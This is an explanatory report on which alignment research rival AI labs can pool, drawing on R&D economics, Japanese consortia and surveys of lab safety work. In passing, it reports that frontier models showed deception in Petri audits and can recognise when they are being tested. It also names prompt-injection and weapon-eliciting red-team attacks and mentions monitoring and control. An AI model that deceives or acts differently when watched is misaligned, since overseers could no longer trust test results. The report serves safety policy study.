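# Which alignment research problems rival AI labs can pool

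## What it means to pool alignment research

Alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave as people intend. Much of it takes place inside a handful of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies compete for the same customers and investors, but they sometimes pool some of this research by sharing findings, data, tools, access to models, staff or money. This report covers which alignment problems rivals can work on in this way and which each will keep to itself.

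In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for testing how AI models behave in awkward situations. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, and an "auditor" model acts it out with the model under test, sending it messages and faking the results of any tools it tries to use. A "judge" model then scores the transcript for deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and other faults. For the release, Anthropic ran 111 of these descriptions on 14 frontier models and found deception among other behaviours. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*, the company had already used Petri in a collaboration with OpenAI. The UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so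 that people across the industry would see its results as neutral.

Labs guard the training recipe far more closely, including the data they select, how they clean and order it, the computing power they use and the many adjustments their engineers make. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) graded 13 developers on what they disclose and found them most secretive about training data, training compute, and the use and effects of their models after release. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the size of the fall is hard to interpret because the team also rewrote many of its criteria. Companies tend to publish test results, though with little detail about method. IBM's score of 95 shows that much greater openness is possible, but the five developers in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the labs'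 industry body, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid ranking at the bottom but have little reason to aim for the top.

### Four kinds of alignment work

Developers need alignment research because they don't write a model's behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers until the outputs score well, but a model that scores well can still act badly in a situation its developers never tried. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from labs, governments and universities, defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values". It adds that current work focuses more on behaviour.

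Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. One might measure whether a model can break into a computer network, and another whether it lies when lying would help it finish a task. Labs base release decisions on the results. Some models can now recognise when they are being tested, and when they do, good behaviour in the test is weak evidence that they will behave well elsewhere.

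Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Researchers look in these computations for patterns that correspond to a concept or a step of reasoning. They hope to catch models that give the right answer for the wrong reason, which a test of outputs could miss. The work usually requires direct access to the model's internals.

Red-teaming is trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. A red-teamer might coax a model into explaining how to make a weapon, or hide commands in a web page for an AI agent to read. This produces a record of successful attacks that developers can use to repair the model, but that an attacker could also use.

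Oversight methods are ways to supervise a model's work, in training or in use, including work too hard for people to check unaided. A lab may have one model review code another has written, or have a monitor read a model's step-by-step reasoning for signs of trouble. Casper and Mindermann report that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so human operators may struggle to verify the overseer.

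### What makes research precompetitive

Research is precompetitive when rivals are willing to share its results because they compete on what they later build with them. Electronics firms, for example, share the USB connector and compete on the devices it connects. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) explains that a connector maker gains little by departing from the standard, because its product would then not fit most devices.

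Appropriability is how much of a result's commercial benefit its developer can keep. A firm that invents a better battery can keep a great deal through patents, secrecy or getting to market early, but a firm that invents a better plug can keep very little, because a plug is worth something only when others use it too. A spillover is the benefit that other firms get from one firm's research without paying for it. Once the plug's design is public, for example, every cable maker gains from it. Where spillovers are large, a firm is reluctant to fund the research alone and has a reason to share the cost, and economists have built formal models of joint research on that observation. Competitive sensitivity is how much taking part would reveal about a firm's products, methods, plans or weaknesses. Sharing a plug's dimensions reveals nothing about next year's phone, but a joint study of battery fires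 might reveal a good deal, even if every firm in the study wants to prevent them.

Rival labs can probably share Petri without losing much of a competitive advantage. Customers are unlikely to choose a chatbot because its maker owns a deception test, and a rival that runs the test learns mainly about its own model. Labs have more reason to keep the training recipe private, since it could help a rival build a better product.

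Which research labs can pool depends partly on what customers will pay for. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says Anthropic has tried since its founding to get AI companies to compete on safety, in a "race to the top". If that succeeds, a bank might choose one model over another because it is harder to trick. The technique that made it harder to trick would then be a selling point, and its owner would have a commercial reason to keep it private. Casper and Mindermann are more hopeful, holding that research on managing AI's risks is often in the interest of all parties, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. They point to Boeing and Airbus, which build competing aircraft but collaborate on safety information and standards.

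The exception for intellectual property may be large. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) observed in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that research ideas, results, datasets and code can be hard to separate from a company's product plans and technical infrastructure. A lab may be willing to share the idea behind a safety technique but unable to share the code without exposing the system around it.

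### The forms of pooling

Some forms of pooling commit a lab to far more than others, and publication commits it to the least. A lab that publishes a paper gives up exclusive use of the finding but still chooses the topic, the timing and the level of detail.

Releasing a tool or a dataset has greater drawbacks for a lab, because a rival can use working code the same day and somebody has to maintain it. A lab that hands the tool to an outside body, as Anthropic did with Petri, also gives up its say over how the tool develops.

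Some knowledge should not be published, such as a trick that defeats a model's safeguards, but labs can share it in confidence under an agreement that limits who sees it. Each lab that does so admits weaknesses to its competitors and relies on them to keep the information private. Private talks between competitors also raise legal concerns. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, writes that labs want to collaborate but fear antitrust liability. However, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, sees no need for a waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

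In cross-testing, one lab runs its evaluations on a rival's model. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025, briefly opening closely guarded models to each other to find blind spots in their own internal tests, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. The Information's September 2026 report, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, suggests that both still see value in it. The tested lab lets a competitor find its model's faults, and if the results become public, it loses some control over how people learn of them.

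Labs can also pay outsiders, such as university groups, from a common fund. The labs give up some control, since the grantees choose their methods and publish what they find, but they reveal almost nothing about their own models. The Frontier Model Forum, which Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded in 2023, has run such a fund. Google's founding announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, lists safety research among the group's core objectives.

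In a joint project, researchers from two or more labs work on one question. The labs have to agree on the question and commit the time of people they cannot easily replace. It is also hard to control what researchers disclose in conversation, because an engineer who explains why a method failed on her company's model reveals something about the model.

A joint laboratory is the largest commitment. The rivals set up a separate organisation with its own staff and budget, and fund it for several years. No member can decide alone what the laboratory studies, and each normally has to share the results with every other member, including any that contributed less.

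Forms of pooling that take more commitment do not always expose more. A fund for outside researchers ties up more money than a cross-test but reveals far less about a lab's work. A problem may therefore suit one form of pooling and not another. A collection of attacks that work on current models is dangerous to publish, because attackers could use it, but may suit a confidential exchange. A tool for examining a model's internals suits open release, but a joint study with the same tool could require one lab to show a rival its model's weights, the internal numbers that would let the rival run a copy. All the labs might fund a university group to study how deception arises in small public models, but none of them would give that group access to its training data.

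### Why the question matters in late 2026

The labs are under intense commercial pressure. By September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had been profitable for two consecutive quarters. Karpf (2026) judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it was also outcompeting OpenAI. Karpf, a critic of the industry, doubts that companies in such a race should police themselves, and a similar doubt would apply to a joint research body funded by the same companies.

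Each lab maintains its own small safety staff. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* puts it at less than 5 percent of the workforce at one of five large companies and gives lower maximums for the other four, down to 1 percent. When small teams at several companies each build much the same test, most of that work adds nothing new. Checking the same model twice is less wasteful, because a second team with different habits may catch what the developer's own team missed. That was the purpose of the 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic.

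The labs also share the damage if one of them causes an accident. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear operators created and funded a body to evaluate one another's plants and share the findings. OpenAI cited this in 2019 as an example of what a common threat can bring about. AI companies experienced a milder version of such shared damage in 2026. After a breach involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its own training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). By September governments were scrutinising several AI hacking incidents, and *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind and Anthropic were arguing for industry-led standards.

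By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a standards body and aiming to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The statement is good evidence that staff at rival labs share a worry, but weaker evidence that their employers will share research, because signing it didn't require any lab to give up something it could have sold.

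The case for cooperation predates these events. Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, set out an early version in 2019. Safety work takes time and money. Buyers cannot easily judge whether an AI system is safe, and much of the harm from an unsafe one may fall on people who never bought it, so the market rewards caution less than it should. If being first is an advantage, a company can gain ground by cutting back on safety work. Its rivals then cut back to keep up, and each company ends up in roughly the same position as before, with a riskier product. This is a collective action problem, because all the companies would be better off if they all cooperated, but each expects to do better by defecting.

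In this argument, cooperating means maintaining an acceptable investment in safety while competing on everything else. A company will cooperate when it expects to gain more by doing so, given the chance that rivals reciprocate, than by cutting corners. Five things make cooperation more likely: trust that others will reciprocate, a large gain when everyone cooperates, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain for one that defects, and a large loss when everyone defects. Joint research is one of four remedies that Askell and colleagues propose, and it affects several of these factors. A shared solution to a safety problem can make caution easier, so a company loses less ground by using the solution and gains less by skipping it. Researchers who work together also learn who is investing in what, which makes promises easier to believe.

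The argument relies on the advantage of being first. Askell and colleagues concede that this advantage may be weak in AI, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and often do better, and they present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios. The argument is also more definite about why companies should share than about what they should share. Askell and colleagues call for a fuller list of possible collaborations and suggest including formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification), common benchmarks, shared datasets for safety research, and defences against faked images and audio. They do not work out what a company would lose by sharing in each case.

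## When joint research pays rival firms

Since the 1980s, economists have studied what rival firms gain and lose by cooperating on research. They usually study a simpler case than AI safety, in which manufacturers do research to cut their production costs. Much of this work starts from a model by d'Aspremont and Jacquemin in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988). They compared what happens when two competing firms decide separately how much research to do and when they decide together. One of the real cases they had in mind was Japan's chip consortium, whose members shared basic research but remained rivals in the market.

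### A market with two sellers

The two firms sell the same product, and the price P falls as they make more of it:

P = a − b(q₁ + q₂)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the amounts the firms make, a is the price at which nobody would buy, and b is how far the price drops with each extra unit. Before any research, a unit costs A to make. If firm 1 does an amount of research x₁, its own unit cost falls by x₁ and its rival's falls by βx₁, although the rival has paid nothing. The spillover β lies between 0 and 1, so at β = 0.2 the rival gets a fifth of the saving for free. Firm 1 benefits from its rival's research in the same way, which makes its unit cost

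A − x₁ − βx₂

Research costs γx²/2, where γ measures how expensive research is. Because of the square, twice as much research costs four times as much.

The firms choose their research first. Then, knowing both firms' costs, they choose how much to make. To solve the model, one works backwards from the output decision. Each firm makes the amount that earns it the most, given what the other makes. For firm 1 that is

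q₁ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3b

The term (2β − 1)x₂ is the effect of the rival's research on firm 1's output. This research raises firm 1's output by lowering firm 1's costs, and reduces it by lowering the rival's costs. A firm's output responds twice as strongly to its own cost as to its rival's, so the first effect has a weight of 2β, the second has a weight of 1, and they cancel out when β is one half.

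A firm that decides alone adds research until the last unit brings in no more profit than it costs, and ignores what this does to its rival. Research per firm is then

(a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

Firms that decide together choose the research that maximises their combined profit, and afterwards compete for customers as before. They count the effect on each other, so the 2 − β that a lone firm cares about becomes (2 − β) + (2β − 1), which is 1 + β. Research per firm is then

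(a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

Cooperation therefore raises research only if 1 + β is greater than 2 − β, that is, if β is greater than one half.

Suppose that a = 20, A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 2. The formulas then give these results for each firm:

| Spillover β | Research, apart | Research, jointly | Fall in unit cost, apart | Fall in unit cost, jointly | Profit, apart | Profit, jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
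| 0.2 | 2.63 | 1.59 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 12.3 | 13.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.75 | 3.13 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| 1.0 | 1.43 | 4.00 | 2.9 | 8.0 | 16.3 | 20.0 |

At β = 0.2, each extra unit of a firm's research lowers its rival's output by 0.2. Part of the firm's reward for research is therefore business taken from its rival, which is not a gain for the two firms combined. When they decide together, they no longer have this incentive, and research drops from 2.63 to 1.59. At β = 0.8, each extra unit of research raises the rival's output by 0.2. A firm deciding alone does less research because it pays the full cost while its rival also gets four fifths of the saving. When the firms decide together, they count both firms' savings, and research rises from 1.75 to 3.13.

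Profit rises in both cases. As d'Aspremont and Jacquemin point out, cooperating firms can always choose the same research they would have done separately, so they never earn less. At low spillovers, they earn more by doing less research. Two labs could have a sound commercial reason to coordinate on a safety technique that customers pay for, and both could end up doing less work on it. Rivals' desire to cooperate is therefore poor evidence that cooperation will produce more research.

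Buyers also do badly if the firms cooperate on sales as well as research. At β = 0.8, two firms that also agree on output do even more research, 3.78 each, because they don't undercut each other and so keep more of what their research earns. But together they make only 8.4 units instead of 10.4, and the price is 11.6 instead of 9.6. With no cooperation, the price would have been 11.2.

There is no obvious way to measure the spillover β for alignment research, but we can say what raises or lowers it. In a correction to their paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) name three influences. Generic research spills over more than work on a specific product, because its owner finds it harder to keep the benefit. Results also carry over more easily between standardised products than between very different ones. The contract matters too, because members of a joint project learn more from one another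 than outsiders do, and an integrated laboratory with perfect communication would have a β of 1. Firms therefore partly determine β when they choose how to cooperate.

### Sharing results without sharing the work

In the 1988 model, firms that cooperate agree on how much research to do, but no more knowledge passes between them than before. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, separated the effects of sharing results from those of agreeing on how much research to do. They found that firms that share all their results but still decide alone how much research to do make less technical progress and charge higher prices than firms that don't cooperate at all. Firms that cooperate in both ways do better than under any other arrangement. Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, summarise the result as lower prices for buyers and higher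 profits for the firms.

The bottom row of the table shows why. At β = 1, each firm gets the full benefit of the other's research and can wait for the other to do it. Research falls to 1.43 per firm, and unit costs fall by 2.9, less than the 3.2 at β = 0.2 with no agreement. Both firms still earn more than at β = 0.2 because they spend much less on research. If they also agree on how much research to do, each does 4.00, and unit costs fall by 8.0.

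A pledge by AI labs to publish all their safety findings would have the same weakness if it didn't commit them to a set amount of research. The labs could like the pledge and still do less safety research in total because of it. A pool needs rules about what each member contributes, such as money, computing time or staff, as well as rules about access to the results.

Real labs also differ in how much of their research leaks to rivals. Atallah (2005), in *Research Joint Ventures Cartelization with Asymmetric R&D Spillovers*, found that a firm prefers to compete when it receives much of its rival's research but leaks little of its own. Such a firm already receives most of what a joint venture would offer. A secretive lab whose rival publishes freely is in this position and would need some other reason to join a pool. In Atallah's model, two firms form a full joint venture when they leak to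 a similar degree. When one leaks much more than the other, they agree on research spending but do not share everything.

Firms can also do joint and private research at the same time. In *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D*, two firms do both, and what they learn from the joint work makes their private work more productive. The joint share is between 20 and 80 percent of the total and rises with spillovers. AI labs could likewise pool the part of a research area whose results leak to rivals anyway and compete on the rest.

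### What else affects the decision

D'Aspremont and Jacquemin acknowledged that their model ignored "many crucial aspects of R&D activities". One is that a firm must understand a result before it can use it. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that firms do research partly to learn from others. A firm's ability to use outside research, called its absorptive capacity, depends on its own staff and research.

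Aghion and Jaravel explain in *Knowledge Spillovers* that spillovers, which usually discourage research, can increase it because of absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to learn from others' work. When there is more to learn from competitors, a firm has more reason to employ people who can learn it. Cohen and Levinthal offer suggestive evidence in *Absorptive Capacity*. Using data on American businesses, they found that spillovers had a positive effect on research in two groups of industries, though they cautioned that this was not a direct test of their model.

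Joint alignment research can't replace a lab's own. If a lab closed its interpretability team because a consortium was doing the work, it might soon have nobody who could apply the consortium's findings to its models. Safety teams are already small, so a consortium that relies on staff borrowed from its members could leave them less able to use its findings.

To make money from an invention, a firm also needs things like factories, a sales force and a repair service. David Teece's *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) calls these complementary assets, and argues that when an invention is easy to copy, the profit tends to go to firms whose complementary assets are not. EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner, lost the market within a few years to firms such as General Electric that were better equipped to sell scanners to hospitals and maintain them.

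For an AI lab, those assets include computing power, customers and records of how people use its models. Suppose a small lab publishes a way to catch dangerous outputs by having a second model read everything the first one writes. The labs with the most computing power can run it on the most traffic, so they may benefit more than the small lab. For the same reason, a large lab that earns its money from its product may lose little by giving away a technique that slightly improves every lab's product.

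The duopoly model also omits the harm a firm can suffer from a rival's misfortune, and this omission matters more for safety. AI labs face this harm because they share the damage from a serious accident. If sharing a technique lowers the chance of an accident at a rival by d, and such an accident would cost the sharer L, the sharer gains d × L on average, even if the rival gives nothing back. For example, if the technique cuts the rival's risk from 3 percent a year to 2 percent, and an accident would cost the sharer $5 billion from lost sales and stricter rules, sharing is worth $50 million a year. It pays if secrecy would have earned less than that. The gain is smaller if the rival responds to the lower risk by releasing models sooner.

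In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for both countries. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, add that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI companies. If labs work together, each gains a stake in the others' commitment to safety while still competing on products.

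### How safety research differs from cost-cutting

In the duopoly model, research always makes the product cheaper to produce, so a firm that does more research sells more. Some alignment research has a similar effect, such as training from human feedback, which also makes models more useful. But much of it doesn't help sales. A monitor adds to the cost of every answer, and a thorough test can delay a release. Much of the benefit goes to people who are not customers, so a lab may be unable to profit from a safety technique even if no rival ever copies it. In the duopoly model, returns are poor because rivals can use the results, and an agreement between the firms can fix that. When nobody will pay for the result, an agreement only lets the labs share the cost of the research.

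Who receives a leak also matters. If a cost-cutting method leaks, the worst outcome for its owner is a cheaper competitor, but a leaked red-teaming result can also help attackers.

Finally, a manufacturer can see whether its unit cost has fallen, but a lab has no equally good measure of whether its model has become safer. If all the labs adopt one joint test, they all miss any fault that the test fails to detect. Kamien and Zang showed that two competing joint ventures can sometimes produce lower prices than one industry-wide venture, and that in those cases exactly two is best. Their reason was competition, but safety research also benefits from having two groups because groups that work independently are less likely to make the same mistake.

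### Three tests for a piece of research

These arguments suggest three tests, each of which a lab could apply before deciding whether to pool a piece of research.

**Appropriability** is how much of a result's benefit the developer can keep. A lab could ask whether any customer would pay more for the result, or choose the lab because of it, and how many months it would take a rival to work out the result if the lab kept it secret. It should check whether a rival could profit from the result without similar computing power, data or customers. It should also ask whether the result would be worth more if everyone used it. A shared test would be, for example, because buyers can't compare scores from different tests.

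A lab considering joint research should list who else would gain from its spillovers, including rivals, the public and anyone who might misuse the result. For each rival, the lab could ask whether that rival has the staff to use the finding, and whether its use would prevent an accident that would hurt the whole industry. Safety research can also make a model more useful or powerful as a side effect, which is called a capability externality. To check for this, the lab can ask its product team whether they want the result. If they are eager to have it, a rival's product team will be too.

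To judge how competitively sensitive a project is, a lab could list what its partners would need to see, such as weights, training data, an unreleased model or records of past failures, and then ask what a competent rival could infer from them. A project can reveal sensitive information even when its findings are harmless. The lab should also ask whether it could do the same work on a public model, or through a neutral host, a body that runs the shared programme and does not compete with the members.

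| Can the developer keep the benefit? | Who else gains? | What does taking part reveal? | Likely arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | Rival labs, soon | Little | Open pooling |
| Very little | Rival labs, soon | A good deal | Neutral host or confidential exchange |
| Very little | Rival labs, but also attackers | Little or much | Confidential exchange with few members |
| Very little | Mainly the public, or labs in the distant future | Little | Government or philanthropic funding |
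| Most of it | Rival labs, whose products would improve | Little or much | Private research |

Pooling works best when all the labs need a result, none can sell it, and the work reveals little that a lab wants to keep private. Each lab then benefits from the result, and an agreement on contributions discourages them from leaving the work to others. Competitive concerns usually affect how labs pool research more than whether they do, because an intermediary can often keep a lab's confidential information from its rivals.

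Outside funding makes more sense when research mostly benefits people outside the labs. Ten labs that each gain almost nothing from a piece of research will not pay much for it even together, but governments and philanthropists can fund it for everyone else's benefit. They may also have to fund research that would benefit the public but cost the labs money, for instance by showing that a profitable kind of product is unsafe.

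Whether a lab benefits from sharing its research can change over time. If regulators began to require explanations of how models reach decisions, a lab with good interpretability tools could sell them and might stop sharing them. A training trick that gives a lab an advantage this year may be common knowledge next year, when the lab would lose little by sharing it.

### Ratings for rival states

Bucknall and colleagues asked a similar question about countries, mainly the United States and China. They considered four ways in which cooperation on AI safety could go wrong. It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, as a side effect. It could help a rival catch up. It could expose sensitive information, for example about a country's digital infrastructure. And it could give a partner an opportunity to do harm, such as planting a backdoor, a hidden way into a shared system. They then rated four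 areas of research for each risk:

| Research area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Advances a rival's capabilities | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
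| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification methods check claims about AI, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Partners can limit what they learn about each other by agreeing in advance which facts to check. One partner could still build a way to fake compliance into the methods, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing them in the open and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw.

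Protocols are written procedures, for example for reporting accidents. They mostly record what everyone already knows, so there is little to leak, although countries have sometimes used standard-setting to favour their own companies. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research, which carries more risk because a partner could also use the computers to build something dangerous.

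Evaluations rate worse than one might expect for research that only measures things. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may require expert knowledge that governments want to keep secret. Testers also look for ways to get the best possible performance out of a model, and these can improve the product. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. Other evaluations, such as tests for false or biased answers, carry less risk. The rating for infrastructure also covers projects with very different risks. General testing software such as the British government's Inspect, for instance, reveals little about anyone's systems.

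The ratings are a useful guide to what rivals might fear, but companies cannot adopt them unchanged. The risks to capabilities correspond to the spillover test, and the risk to secrets corresponds to competitive sensitivity. Nothing corresponds to appropriability, because the study is about national security, not sales. The study also rates only the risks of cooperation and leaves the benefits for later work. This favors protocols, which get the best ratings partly because writing them involves so little new research. A pool that chose projects only by lowest risk could therefore end up producing mainly documents.

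Two later documents build on this study's idea of common ground between rivals. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defined "areas of mutual interest" as results that developers would find it in their own interest to share widely. In the 2026 edition, Casper and Mindermann define them as results on which developers can collaborate with minimal downside. The newer definition is easier to satisfy, but a low downside doesn't give a company a reason to fund the research.

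The 2026 edition includes certain risk evaluations among these areas and cites Bucknall and colleagues, who had judged evaluations harder to cooperate on than verification or protocols. The two views are compatible if the evaluations avoid dangerous knowledge, but Mindermann worked on both papers, so the views are not independent. Casper and Mindermann's first example is the risk threshold, a test result that should trigger an action such as delaying a release. A lab reveals little by sharing its thresholds, and it benefits if its rivals adopt equally strict ones.

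### What companies research on their own

Another way to find out which research needs outside money is to look at what companies already do. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers into nine areas and added two areas in which they found no papers. For each area, they asked whether the work would improve a company's reputation, help it satisfy regulators or make its products more useful.

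| Research area | Papers | Main incentives for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | Strong for methods that quickly make models more helpful, weak for speculative ones |
| Interpretability | 19 | Attracts researchers, may satisfy future rules, could lead to better models |
| Robustness (good behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | Strong, because it opens up high-stakes uses |
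| Safety evaluations | 9 | Strong, because regulators increasingly require them |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Weak, because remedies could limit what a model can do |
| Honesty | 3 | Strong if the methods work, because customers want reliable answers |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's training methods) | 2 | Weak, because any benefit is far off |
| Unlearning (removal of dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Moderate, because it also helps with privacy law |
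| Model organisms (models built with a fault for study) | 1 | Weak, because results could cause alarm or legal liability |
| Multi-agent safety (risks when AI systems interact) | 0 | Mixed, because it is useful but blame for failures is unclear |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 | Modest, because it mainly allows wider use of models |

Delaney and colleagues expected research on model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to progress slowly without outside support. Delaney and Guest developed the point in a later article, *AI Companies’ Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, and called on governments and philanthropists to fill the gaps.

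The same fact can give a company a reason to do research and a reason not to share it. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do more work on honesty because it would make their products more reliable, and noted that they might keep it unpublished for the same reason. Robustness research may also stay private, because it could help attackers. Yet human feedback, the area with the most papers, is also among the most commercially useful. The labs evidently shared a good deal of work that they could have tried to keep private, though a count of published papers can't show how much they held back. They may have expected rivals to discover the work soon, or valued the reputation that sharing it gave them among researchers.

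Multi-agent safety is the clearest case in which the labs might need to pool their research as well as get outside money. If models from two companies cause an accident together, each company can blame the other, so neither has much reason to study the problem alone. To test how their models interact, the companies would have to work together or give an outsider access to both. Delaney and colleagues mention antitrust concerns, trade secrets and the effort of coordination as obstacles.

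Companies have strong reasons to work on safety evaluations, but they also benefit from tests that are easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend independent funding for evaluations, however much companies spend on them. Hiring an outside firm to write the tests only partly solves the problem, because the firm may want to please its customers. A pool of labs would have a similar conflict of interest, since all its members would be taking the tests.

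The paper counts are rough. The first version left out some relevant papers because of an error in the team's code, which the team later corrected. An interpretability researcher, commenting on a forum post about *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, estimated that the study missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work. The data also stop in mid-2024. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take up control research if outsiders showed that it was promising, and labs now routinely use AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

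*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) extended the data to March 2025 and to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. It found that company research concentrates on aligning and testing models before release and neglects what happens when people use them. Companies hold much of the evidence about that use in their records of conversations and complaints. The public would benefit most from this research, but outside funding alone would not be enough, because researchers would also need access to those records.

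## What productive research consortia had in common

In the duopoly model, joint research adds most when each firm's results would help its rival anyway. Japan is a good place to check that prediction because its government sponsored many consortia, organisations through which several firms fund or carry out joint research. Sakakibara, in *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan*, counts 237 such consortia between 1959 and 1992, involving 1,171 companies. In the best known, the VLSI project of 1975 to 1985, all the major Japanese chipmakers worked on manufacturing methods. They led the world market afterwards, and governments in Europe, the United States and South Korea started their own consortia.

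### Evidence from Japan

*Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997; final version 1998) was the first large statistical study of these projects. It used patents to measure firms' research output and tested whether firms that joined more projects got more patents for the same spending. Each additional project in a year raised a firm's patents per research dollar by 4 to 8 percent, partly because members learned from one another.

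Strong firms may simply join more projects. The supplementary tables that Branstetter and Sakakibara (1998) released with the final version include a stricter test, which compares each firm only with itself in other years between 1983 and 1989. In this test, an extra project is associated with about 2.3 percent more American patents, a result on the edge of statistical significance, and with no clear change in research spending. Estimates for a single technology can be higher. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), a series from a Washington think tank, reports that a 2018 study of Japanese robot research found a 13 percent gain from taking part in government consortia.

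In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), Branstetter and Sakakibara studied how consortia differed. They collected almost every project between companies that the Japanese government backed from 1980 to 1992, and could match about 145 of them to data on the members. Patent office officials helped them identify the patent classes each project targeted. They then counted patents in those classes before, during and after the project, both for members and for comparable firms that had stayed out. They repeated the counts with American patents, since a Japanese firm would file abroad only for its more promising ideas. Members' patenting rose more than that of the other firms, but only by about 5 percent in the strictest comparison.

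Nobody can observe spillovers directly, so Branstetter and Sakakibara measured how much two firms could learn from each other by how similar their patents were:

proximity = (F₁ · F₂) / √[(F₁ · F₁)(F₂ · F₂)]

F₁ and F₂ are the two firms' patent counts by technical field, and the dot means multiplying the counts field by field and adding the products. A firm with three patents in lasers and four in circuits has a proximity of 0.96 to a firm with four in lasers and three in circuits, and of 0 to a firm that has patents only in engines. The measure of rivalry was how often two members met in 591 narrowly defined product markets. The measure of basic research came from a survey in which research managers placed their project on a scale from basic to highly applied.

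The table converts their estimates into the effect of one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average consortium and one well above average.

| Trait of the consortium | Change in members' patents | How firm the estimate is |
|---|---|---|
| Members work on similar technology | 10 to 26 percent more | Statistically clear in every version |
| Research is more basic | 33 to 38 percent more | Clear, but from a much smaller sample |
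| Members sell in the same markets | 4 to 8 percent fewer | Often not significant, and the sign changes in the smaller sample |

The first result fits the theory well. The second does too, but managers rated their projects at or near the end, when a project that had produced no product may have looked more basic in hindsight. The evidence on rivalry is in the direction the theory predicts but is too weak to rely on. Frontier labs would score high on both measures that compare members. They work on much the same technology, so they could learn a great deal from one another, but they also sell to the same customers.

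A consortium's budget made little difference to its results. Branstetter and Sakakibara infer that a consortium's design matters more than the money spent on it, though they concede that poor spending data could also explain this.

Members may also have held back discoveries. Before 1990 the government often required that patents from joint work go to the consortium rather than the firm that made the discovery. In the fifth year after a project began, members patented about 74 percent more than outside firms with similar records. The lead fell to 14 percent by the eighth year, when many projects were closing, then rose to 86 percent in the ninth. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that firms delayed patenting useful discoveries until the consortium had ended and they could own the patents. The firms may also have needed those years to build on what they had learned. If the suspicion is right,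 requiring members to give all their results to the pool can lead them to delay their best ones.

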